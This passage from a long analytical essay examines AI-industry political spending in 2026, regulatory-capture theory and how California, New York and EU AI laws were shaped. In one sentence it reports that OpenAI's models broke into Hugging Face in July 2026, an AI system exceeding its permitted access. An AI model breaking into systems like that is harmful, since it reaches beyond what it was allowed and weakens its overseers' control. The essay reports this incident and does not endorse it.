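In July Anthropic also wrote that the donation was one way "to raise the salience of this urgent policy debate". So a frontier lab paid to make people care more about AI policy, which is part of what its critics allege, but its public announcements undercut the charge that it did so covertly. In the February announcement, Anthropic cited a poll in which 69% of Americans already thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

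Anthropic seems to have supplied less than half of Public First Action's money. The group said it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million. That would be at most a quarter of the total. Adding Anthropic's $20 million July gift to both figures gives $40 million out of at least $100 million, or no more than 40%. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded the group, said it had raised $30 million from other organisations before Anthropic gave anything. Outsiders cannot check any of this, because Public First Action does not name its other donors.

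Anthropic barred the group from using its gifts to influence elections, but the gifts can still help candidates indirectly. If they pay for the group's educational work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Transformer calculated that at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors had passed through Public First Action to its super PACs. Anthropic's staff also gave to those super PACs under their own names. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page on a campaign finance tracker run by the writer Molly White, lists $3.15 million from six employees, including $1 million from Amodei. More than $2 million of that money arrived in the two weeks before the network's most important primary.

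### Leading the Future and the lobbyists

Leading the Future wants a single federal rulebook for AI that overrides stricter state laws. Almost all of its disclosed money came from four people. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists $80.8 million in donations to the network's super PACs, including $25 million each from Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. Brockman is OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, so all four would probably gain if states could not regulate the industry. Leading the Future claimed $125 million in the second half of 2025 alone, but NOTUS noted that this included affiliated nonprofits.

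Transformer, which is usually sympathetic to AI safety, pointed out that Leading the Future was more open about its donors than Public First Action. But Leading the Future was less open about where the money went. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, reported that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules.

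Meta built its own network of at least four super PACs and had more than $65 million in them, according to The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power*. It had spent only $1.9 million of that by late June, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026).

Three of the biggest technology companies also outspend the labs on lobbying. Issue One, a political reform group, collected the companies' federal disclosures for April to June 2026. Meta spent nearly $6 million, Alphabet (Google's parent) $5.3 million, Microsoft about $3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. These totals cover all lobbying, so Meta's includes much besides AI.

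The newer companies were catching up. Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI nearly doubled its own, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Nvidia increased its spending nearly eightfold in 2025, to almost $5 million, according to Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*.

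Industry money also reaches the people politicians consult. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) compares AI companies with the tobacco firms that paid for research casting doubt on the harms of smoking. It cites a 2020 study which found that 88% of AI faculty at a few prestigious universities had at some point received funding from large technology companies or worked for them. That figure shows how common the ties are, but not whether they changed anyone's findings.

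### The sums by side

| Side | Money | Sum | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter rules | Grants from technology donors over about a decade | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Press estimate |
| | Raised by Public First Action to 30 June 2026 | More than $80 million | Its own claim, with most donors undisclosed |
| | Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action | $40 million | Disclosed by Anthropic |
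| | Spent by Public First's super PACs | $23.3 million | Disclosed, but before final filings |
| | Future of Life Institute's payments to creators | $100,000 a month | Its stated plan |
| Lighter or only federal rules | Raised by Leading the Future and affiliates, July to December 2025 | $125 million | Its own claim |
| | Raised by Leading the Future's super PACs | $80.8 million | Disclosed |
| | Spent by Leading the Future's super PACs | $37.6 million | Disclosed |
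| | Raised by its nonprofit, Build American AI | Unknown | Undisclosed |
| | Held by Meta's super PACs | More than $65 million | Press estimate |
| Both | Federal lobbying by six companies, April to June 2026 | About $19 million | Disclosed, all subjects |

The rows overlap, so they cannot be added up. The fairest comparison is between the two networks' election spending, where Leading the Future spent about $1.60 for every dollar Public First spent. The safety side may well have spent more on research and advocacy over a longer period, but nobody can compare the two sides properly while large nonprofits on both do not disclose their donors.

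Both networks also spent money to look bipartisan, each through one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Outside its largest race, Public First spent $2.4 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans. Backing candidates from both parties is therefore weak evidence of a bipartisan movement, because donors can arrange it.

### Fear of losing to China

Opponents of regulation use fear too. McBride's essay warned that stifling American innovation would give adversaries "new opportunities to challenge or surpass" the United States. This tactic predates the debate over AI. The Washington Post reported in 2020 that Facebook was helping to set up American Edge, a group that later argued that tighter rules on American technology companies would help China.

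Anthropic makes a version of the same argument for a different purpose. In its July announcement, it called the lead of the United States and its allies "tenuous" and asked for tighter controls on chips. Public First Action also lists keeping advanced technology away from China among its aims. Tighter chip controls would reduce Nvidia's sales and weaken the competition American labs face.

The warnings about China and about extinction both concern a future that voters cannot inspect, and companies that repeat either one stand to gain. People who distrust one warning because somebody profits from it should, to be consistent, distrust the other for the same reason.

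### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

The most expensive fight between the two networks was the Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had led the effort to pass the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires major AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophes. Leading the Future had opposed his original bill but accepted a weaker version. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that the group still wanted Bores to lose.

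According to White's tracker, Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores and Public First spent $13.2 million for him. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. Larsen attributed the pledge to what he called OpenAI's threats to "make examples of candidates". A rival candidate, Jack Schlossberg, told Bores that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

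On 23 June Bores lost to Micah Lasher, although the larger of the two networks backed him. Lasher had also supported the RAISE Act, and Carson had said a week earlier, "We win either way." If Leading the Future spent its $8.2 million to get a congressman who would leave AI companies alone, the money was wasted.

It may have been trying to frighten other politicians instead. A legislator considering a similar bill in another state might remember what happened to Bores, even if voters there have never heard of him. Spending can deter legislators in this way without changing anyone's opinion of AI. However, this campaign seems to have drawn more attention to the issue and more money to the other side. Bores said afterwards that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and Public First Action reported raising $20 million in the last ten days of June.

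### What the money achieved in November

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Among candidates in competitive general election races, the super PAC Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. It spent about $5 million on her, including in her primary. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

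Public First did slightly better. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost his seat. But *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First also spent $960,000 supporting Rhett Marques in an Alabama primary, and that he won the nomination but lost the election. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Democrats did well nearly everywhere that year, so the results reflect the parties' standing more than the effect of AI money.

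A super PAC can inflate its win rate by spending small sums on candidates who are certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculated this effect for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of 18 competitive ones. Its win rate was 91% overall, but 56% in the competitive races, where its money might have mattered.

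Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the autumn. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI. His explanation is plausible, but rewarding likely winners was part of the plan from the start. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

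### How to recognise astroturfing

Astroturfing means disguising a sponsored campaign as a spontaneous one by ordinary people. A campaign with rich backers and paid staff is not astroturf if it is open about them and its supporters are real.

People on both sides faked public support in 2017, when American regulators asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of about 22 million comments were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, using the names of people who had not agreed to it. A single college student had submitted more than 7 million in favour of keeping the rules. Yet polls at the time found that most voters in both parties wanted to keep them, so evidence of fake supporters does not prove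 that there are no real ones.

Investigators of fake grassroots campaigns look for hidden sponsors, identical messages, supporters who deny taking part, and activity that stops when a contract ends. Build American AI, the nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, shows the first sign because it does not disclose its donors. Citation Needed describes it as running "grassroots" organising that presents the industry's agenda as widely popular. This justifies suspicion, but proof would require evidence that its supporters were paid or invented.

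Public First Action also hides its donors, although it is openly a professional lobbying group. Paid videos about AI risk are a problem if viewers cannot tell they are paid for. The planning meeting in Howell Township would have been very hard to fake, because the objectors spoke in front of their own neighbours.

### Whether concern followed the money

Most of the traceable money for influencing the public arrived after the public had become worried. Pew recorded its 14-point jump in concern between December 2022 and August 2023. Leading the Future started two years later, Public First a few months after that, and Anthropic made its first gift in February 2026.

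Philanthropic money is the most likely earlier influence. It funded the organisations that published the pause letter and the statement on extinction in 2023, which may have contributed to the jump in public concern. It also funded people who were ready to speak when reporters called. But donors had been giving for years by 2023 without any visible effect on the public, so ChatGPT's release must explain at least part of the timing.

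The increase in worry in 2026 is harder to separate from the campaigns, because paid creators were already at work. Young adults, who are the most likely to watch creators' videos, drove the rise in Pew's October survey. Messages about extinction also appealed most to this age group in the tests by Trippenbach and colleagues. But the worries that grew most sharply were about schools and the environment, which were not the main subjects of the safety groups' campaigns. The sums were also small. At $100,000 a month, the Future of Life Institute would need almost seven years to spend as much on creators as Leading the Future spent against Bores.

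In several cases the money came after the concern. Leading the Future, a super PAC, appeared about two months after the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws. Public First's founders set it up to oppose Leading the Future, and Public First's largest disclosed individual donor at the time told Transformer that Leading the Future had particularly motivated him.

Pollsters could test the effect of campaign money by comparing places. Public First had spent money in only 14 races by the time of White's tally, so they could ask the same question before and after a campaign, both in those districts and in similar ones:

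effect of campaign = change in concern where money was spent − change in concern elsewhere

If concern rose 12 points in the first group and 8 points in the second, the campaign would probably account for about 4 of the 12 points. Subtracting the second group's rise removes the effect of national news, which reaches both groups. Detecting an effect this small takes large samples. With 1,000 people in each of the four polls and opinion evenly divided, the margin of error for that estimate would be 1.96 × √(4 × 0.25 ÷ 1,000), or about 6 points.

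A rougher comparison is possible for data centres, where the money and public opinion went in opposite directions. In the first months of 2026, most Americans turned against having a data centre nearby, while both election networks were concentrating on congressional primaries. Starting in October, Leading the Future spent $2.5 million through a new super PAC on advertisements for candidates who supported data centres. Stan reported that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day.

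## Testing whether proposed rules favour the leading companies

Election spending shows that AI companies care who writes the rules, but it doesn't show whether the rules favour them. Answering that question requires reading the laws and finding out who wanted which provisions. For more than fifty years, economists have studied how companies profit from regulation. Their work gives a reason to take Sacks's accusation against Anthropic seriously, but it also provides a standard of proof that most such accusations don't meet.

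### How a company can profit from regulation

The theory of regulatory capture comes mainly from the Chicago economist George Stigler. His article *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) does not use the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but it argues that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. An industry could ask for cash instead, but newcomers would then arrive to share it. Limits on oil imports, for example, cost American consumers about $5 billion a year. Stigler estimated that a subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the refiners, but every new refinery could have claimed part of it.

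Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek rules that keep newcomers out. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a new long-distance carrier since its creation in 1938. A critic in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, thinks Stigler went too far in claiming that "as a rule" industries acquire the regulation that governs them.

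A company can also gain by raising its rivals' costs without shutting them out of the market. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) points out that it is better to compete against high-cost firms than low-cost ones. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2016) finds that in many models of markets with few sellers, a company can gain even when its own fixed costs rise by as much as its rivals', or by more.

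Large companies seem more likely than small ones to support strict regulation. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported a strict 2009 tobacco law that its smaller competitors opposed. The economists Macedoni and Weinberger looked for the same pattern in more than 20,000 lobbying reports, using a machine-learning program that classified companies' positions with 86–87% accuracy. A company at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive regulation than one at the 25th. The link was strongest in industries dominated by a few companies and where compliance costs depended little on a company's size.

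Under Macedoni and Weinberger's model, companies of all sizes, including the biggest, should resist a cost that rises with each unit they sell. For AI, this suggests that the labs would accept paperwork, testing and audits but resist liability for damage or limits on training, which could cost the biggest developers most. Macedoni and Weinberger also found that, among companies of similar size, those with a lot of money invested in equipment tended to oppose regulation, while those whose main asset was intellectual property could adapt more easily. Frontier labs depend heavily on both equipment and intellectual property.

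### How bootleggers and Baptists work together

Bruce Yandle joined a federal agency in 1976 hoping to teach regulators some economics, and found that some companies were afraid he would abolish expensive rules that applied to them. His paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules win public support. It argues that alliances like the one behind Sunday liquor laws work best when the public already has a serious concern, such as alcohol, whose "solution" can move money from one group to another.

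Yandle also noticed that regulators like simple rules that treat everyone alike, because these are easier to enforce and leave regulators fewer decisions to get wrong. Such rules often burden small companies most. A law could therefore favour the leading AI labs even if none of them asked for it.

The R Street Institute argues that the labs have a strong motive to support regulation that protects them from competition. Technical leadership has shifted among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and the quality-adjusted price of AI models has fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. Companies facing that much competition might well want the government to slow their rivals, but the same competition gives them a reason to avoid any rule that slows their own next model.

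Groups other than the labs could also be bootleggers. In his letter in The Batch, Ng pointed out that anyone who sells compliance services gains from compliance rules, and complained that a prominent backer of SB 1047 had a conflict of interest. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems for safety while the center's political arm was sponsoring the bill. Hendrycks announced in July 2024 that he would give up his stake. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, all threatened by AI, might use a central AI regulator to protect themselves. Stigler found that railways did this in the 1930s, when they used state weight limits to hold back the new trucking industry.

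### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that people see regulatory capture everywhere but rarely check whether it happened. A motive for capture is a reason to investigate, but doesn't prove it. Researchers often cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, advised a client not to seek the abolition of the federal railway commission because it could be "of great use to the railroads". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter is evidence of what Olney expected, but not of what the commission did.

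Their definition of capture requires that the shift towards the industry's interests be consistent or repeated, and that it happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself", in the words quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*. To prove it, an accuser has to do three things:

1. Say what the public interest requires, in enough detail that someone could disagree.
2. Show that the policy departed from it in the industry's favour.
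3. Show that the industry intended this change and helped to cause it.

Evidence that a rule hurts small companies more than large ones does not meet this standard. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of American drug approval, which established companies can afford more easily than small innovators, though most people would still want someone to check that medicines are safe. Carpenter wrote in ProMarket that capture ranges from weak to strong, and suggested inferring the public interest from the laws Congress has passed. A weakly captured rule can still do more good than harm, in which case the remedy is to fix it.

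### An invented example with a $10 million cost

Suppose a law makes AI developers spend $10 million a year each on tests and reports. The four companies in this table are invented.

| Invented company | Annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost if it covers only revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | $10 billion | 0.1% of revenue | 0.1% of revenue |
| Larger challenger | $510 million | 2% | 2% |
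| Smaller challenger | $490 million | 2% | Nothing |
| Start-up | $20 million | 50% | Nothing |

If a law covers every company, the fixed cost of complying favours the largest ones, as Sacks warned. If it applies only above a threshold of $500 million, start-ups pay nothing and the largest companies bear a cost that their smallest competitors do not. The threshold therefore shifts the burden from small companies to large ones, so an argument about capture that ignores it is weak.

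Even without the threshold, the giant does not automatically gain. Say it wins half of a failed start-up's customers and keeps 30 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales:

gain from each failed start-up = 0.30 × 0.5 × $20 million = $3 million

The law costs the giant $10 million, so it would be $1 million worse off if three start-ups failed and would come out ahead only if a fourth did too. This calculation leaves out the chance that one of the start-ups would have become a serious rival. A giant worried about that might pay much more than $10 million to prevent it.

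Thresholds also create a problem just below the line. If the smaller challenger makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, growing from $490 million to $510 million would bring in $4 million of profit and trigger a $10 million bill. It would have to reach $540 million just to break even:

0.20 × ($540 million − $490 million) = $10 million

A challenger nearing the threshold might delay its growth or sell itself to a larger company that already complies. A threshold can therefore protect start-ups and still discourage the companies most likely to overtake the leaders. Legislators can reduce this effect by phasing in the duties.

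Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do not fit these categories well. A developer that gives its model away may have little revenue, so a revenue threshold could exempt it even if the model is highly capable. But if a law requires developers to be able to shut their models down, an open-weight developer cannot comply once other people have copies, however much it spends. Duties of this kind are therefore a better first test than fees of whether a law targets open models.

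Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating companies according to what they spend on AI research or computing power, which would cover a rich laboratory with no customers and leave out an ordinary start-up.

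### Five rules compared

The table sets out the main American proposals and the European Union's law. Several measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

| Rule | Threshold | Who lobbied which way | What changed in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licences, proposed in 2023 | A level of capability that nobody specified | OpenAI for, IBM against | Congress never passed a version |
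| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz against; Anthropic mildly favourable after amendments; Musk for | Legislators dropped a new state agency and weakened enforcement before harm occurs |
| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for developers above $500 million in revenue | Anthropic for; technology trade groups against | Legislators dropped compulsory audits and added the revenue threshold |
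| New York's RAISE Act, signed in 2025 | $100 million spent on training in the bill legislators passed; $500 million in revenue in the final version | Andreessen Horowitz and trade groups against; OpenAI and Anthropic supported the signed version | The governor had a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models removed, and the largest fine cut from $30 million to $3 million |
| EU AI Act, passed in 2024 | Basic duties for all general-purpose models; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | OpenAI and France's Mistral for lighter duties | Negotiators exempted open-source models from some duties, but not the largest ones |

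The licensing idea is the closest to what Stigler described, because a licence lets the government decide who may compete, but it is also the one that never came close to becoming law. Without a legislative text, nobody can say how it would have worked. A licensing agency could have lowered its threshold over time, or refused every newcomer, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did with long-distance airlines. Like Olney's letter, which records one lawyer's expectations, the proposal is evidence of what one company wanted in 2023.

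### SB 1047 and the simple version of the charge

OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought SB 1047, even though it was the leading labs' best chance if they wanted strict regulation to keep rivals out. The bill would have made developers of very expensive models write safety plans, hire auditors and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and the state could have sued them if they did not. A company that could not spend $100 million training a single model would have had no duties as a developer.

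The big labs' opposition to SB 1047 is strong evidence against the simple claim that they promote fear to get strict laws. It is weaker evidence against Macedoni and Weinberger's theory, which predicts that large companies resist costs that grow with their business. A company that releases more models to more people would have had more to lose in court. The labs might have opposed SB 1047 because of its liability provisions and still have welcomed a law that required only paperwork.

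Small companies also opposed the bill, partly because of a misunderstanding, but also because many start-ups build products on models that Meta gives away. They feared that Meta would stop giving them away if a court could hold it responsible for what others did with them. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, had responded to some of these concerns with amendments that limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and passed responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying somebody else's model.

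Anthropic's part is harder to judge. In July 2024 it asked Wiener to drop the proposed agency and to let the state punish companies mainly after a disaster, rather than for poor precautions beforehand. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This nearly meets the requirement that industry intended and caused a change. It is less clear that the change went against the public interest. Someone who thinks courts should punish only actual damage would call it an improvement, while someone who fears an irreversible disaster would say it removed the most useful part of the bill.

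When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected that it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models could prove just as dangerous. This objection supports regulating more companies, which the labs had not asked for. Many of California's richest companies had lobbied him, and the veto gave them what they wanted, but nobody has shown that their lobbying caused it.

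### Disclosure laws in California and New York

SB 53 is a much milder law. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic endorsed it, but the law would do little to hold back start-ups, because its revenue threshold puts the main burden on companies like Anthropic itself.

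The law could still have raised costs for Anthropic's large rivals. The leading labs already published safety policies of roughly this kind, so the law cost them little, while a less careful competitor would have to catch up. A former congressional staff member told researchers in 2024 that big companies may want their existing practices written into law so that competitors have to operate "at that level". This motive is real but small, because writing a safety policy costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

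The computing threshold did not shut out cheap competition either. DeepSeek's V3, the Chinese open-weight model behind the R1 system that alarmed American investors in January 2025, uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). A standard approximation multiplies these by six:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

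That is about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. Thresholds this high are poorly suited to stopping cheap open-weight rivals, which is evidence against the idea that the labs designed these laws for that purpose.

A subtler charge is that companies accept a weak law to prevent a strong one. For example, when Washington State was considering rules on facial recognition, Microsoft asked for regulation while trying to rule out a ban, according to *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*. Civil liberties campaigners had wanted a halt until the technology met strict conditions.

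Applying this charge to a particular law requires working out what would have happened without that law. In California, Newsom had already vetoed the stronger bill, SB 1047, so the likely alternative to SB 53 was no law at all. After the veto, he asked a group of experts for advice, and their report recommended an emphasis on disclosure similar to SB 53's. One of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047 and ran a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. That is a reason to read the report carefully, but it does not show that the report was wrong.

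New York is a better case for the critics because companies openly tried to change a stronger bill that both houses of its legislature had passed. It would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Industry groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, and she signed the bill only after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with something close to California's law. The main gap in the evidence is why Hochul wanted the changes. She might have wanted New York to match California regardless of the lobbying, and some of her changes, such as a new state office to oversee developers, did not weaken the bill.

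The labs also did not all want the same thing from the beginning. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, had criticised the original RAISE Act as too broad and said its fines might hurt smaller companies. Bores replied that the Act did not apply to small companies. The exchange fits poorly with both the view that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups and the view that it supports every safety law.

### The European Union

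European legislators did not originally plan to regulate general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament proposed duties for developers of these models, and companies tried to limit those duties. According to the forum post *Reverse regulatory capture*, OpenAI had already lobbied against classifying its GPT models as high-risk. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers mostly regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

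Mistral, a French start-up, was at the centre of this campaign. Its adviser and shareholder Cédric O had been France's digital minister. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, cites experts who said that companies had tried to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. A challenger used its political connections to escape a rule that its bigger rivals would have had to follow. This fits Stigler's view that small companies have more influence in politics than in the market. When the American government shared out oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refiners got enough to cover 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest 3.8%.

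Negotiators kept binding duties in the end. All developers of general-purpose models must provide some information about them, with exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models above the threshold, including open-source ones, must also assess serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, so they grow with the company instead of falling hardest on small ones.

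Companies had another chance to influence the rules when the EU drew up a code of practice explaining how to comply with the AI Act. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, report that successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights became optional. Carpenter's test can identify this kind of change because protecting fundamental rights is one of the Act's stated purposes. Companies took part in the drafting and had a clear interest in lighter duties, but showing that they caused the change would require comparing their requests with each draft.

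The leading labs, however, were divided over the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. The duties also seem to have some effect. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Some assessments suggest that American state laws are poorly equipped for such incidents. If the industry had fully captured the EU's law, the AI Office would probably not be asking OpenAI what went wrong.

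### What experts expected in 2024

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition.

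Two of those three doubted that it was happening. One thought AI developers were not yet trying to use regulation to keep out competitors, because they had not turned their products into a business. The other said that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic have since built very large businesses, so the first reason no longer applies. The second still applies to companies that train frontier models from scratch, but not to those that adapt open-weight models cheaply.

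Most of the experts also did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They were describing a danger, and at the time there was little American AI law to capture. Their accounts of how companies use influence are more useful. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct lobbying in 13, and influence over academics in ten. One expert said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than any legislator. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. A lab's letters to legislators are therefore better evidence of its position than its chief executive's speeches.

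Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and experts from advocacy groups may notice industry lobbying more readily than their own. But the result helps correct the argument in Washington, where "regulatory capture" usually means too much regulation.

Thomas Metcalf defends that more familiar worry in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, published in AI & Society in August 2025. In the abstract, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, he warns that powerful organisations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly, and that few people have examined this danger in detail. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Metcalf for three features that make AI vulnerable to capture: the technology changes fast, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies control most of the resources. Legislators who recognise their own ignorance ask experts for help,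 and those experts tend to work for those companies.

All three features are real and are good reasons to design a regulator carefully, but we cannot predict from them which way a captured regulator would lean. A company with better information could persuade officials to burden its rivals, or persuade them that its own product needs no testing. Metcalf's argument therefore supports Sacks and his opponents about equally.

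The R Street Institute would avoid the problem by leaving more of AI governance to private bodies, such as insurers and voluntary standard-setters, which would lose business if they approved unsafe models. Competition might keep these bodies rigorous, but it might also lead them to attract labs by scrutinising models less. Wei and colleagues list private regulators among the institutions that companies can capture.

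### Capture by preventing rules

Birhane and colleagues make the opposite charge to Sacks's. They think companies and governments are together blocking effective rules, and that the public should treat this as an emergency. They listed 27 ways companies can capture policy, from lobbying and political donations to retaliation against whistleblowers, then found 249 examples in 100 news articles. According to the AI Accountability Lab's summary of the study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, the articles covered the EU negotiations and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

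The most common arguments for the companies' position were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape and that the national interest requires light regulation. People who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture use the same arguments.

But the count of 249 does not measure how much capture there was, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure it. An article about lobbying can contain several examples even if the lobbying failed. Their method also treats some public arguments as a means of capture, such as the claim that a particular regulation will slow innovation, which is sometimes true. Carpenter and Moss would ask for the same evidence from Birhane and colleagues as from Sacks.

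It is harder to test whether inaction favours the leading companies than whether a law does, because inaction has no text to compare with the public interest. Polls show that most voters want more regulation in general, but not which bill should have passed. A much firmer starting point is a bill that legislators approved and a governor then weakened, as in New York, or an existing law that officials decline to enforce. One expert told Wei and colleagues that regulators had let technology companies break old rules for as long as ten years because the regulators did not understand what was happening. The expert's example was Facebook letting advertisers target housing advertisements by race.

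Companies can also delay rules by asking for more proof of harm while controlling much of the evidence. Hiscott quotes S. J. Green, who headed research at British American Tobacco and later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". Hiscott proposes starting with rules that make companies register their models and record and report risky behaviour, since these produce the evidence for deciding whether stricter rules are necessary. By that argument, a disclosure law like SB 53 could be a first step towards strong regulation as easily as a substitute for it, depending on what legislators do with the reports.

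Companies can also accept regulation but try to shift it onto others. An expert at a European think tank worried that companies would persuade legislators to move duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that use those models. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) examines a related problem using a mathematical model of two companies, one that builds a base model and another that adapts it. If the law sets a badly designed minimum for the second company's safety spending, the first can cut its own spending and rely on the second to make up the difference. The product can then be less safe than it would have been with no rule. Better-designed rules made the product safer and left both companies better off, so in that model at least, a company's support for a rule did not mean that the rule harmed the public.

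## Judging the AI companies' call for a slowdown in autumn 2026

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act require large developers to assess and report risks, but none of them limits how fast a company may improve its models. In September 2026 Amodei asked for such limits, and several of his rivals agreed. The frontier labs may have sincerely wanted governments to restrain their own most valuable work, or they may have been using a respectable cause to hold back competitors or save money.

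### From the employees' letter to Amodei's proposals

On 28 July, about six weeks before Amodei spoke up, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), eventually had 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They wrote that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that work.

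ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated the request. The signatories wanted the world to have a way to slow AI development, but they did not ask for a slowdown yet.

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, he said AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a senior employee who stayed, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction above 10%, according to *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) in the left-leaning *American Prospect*.

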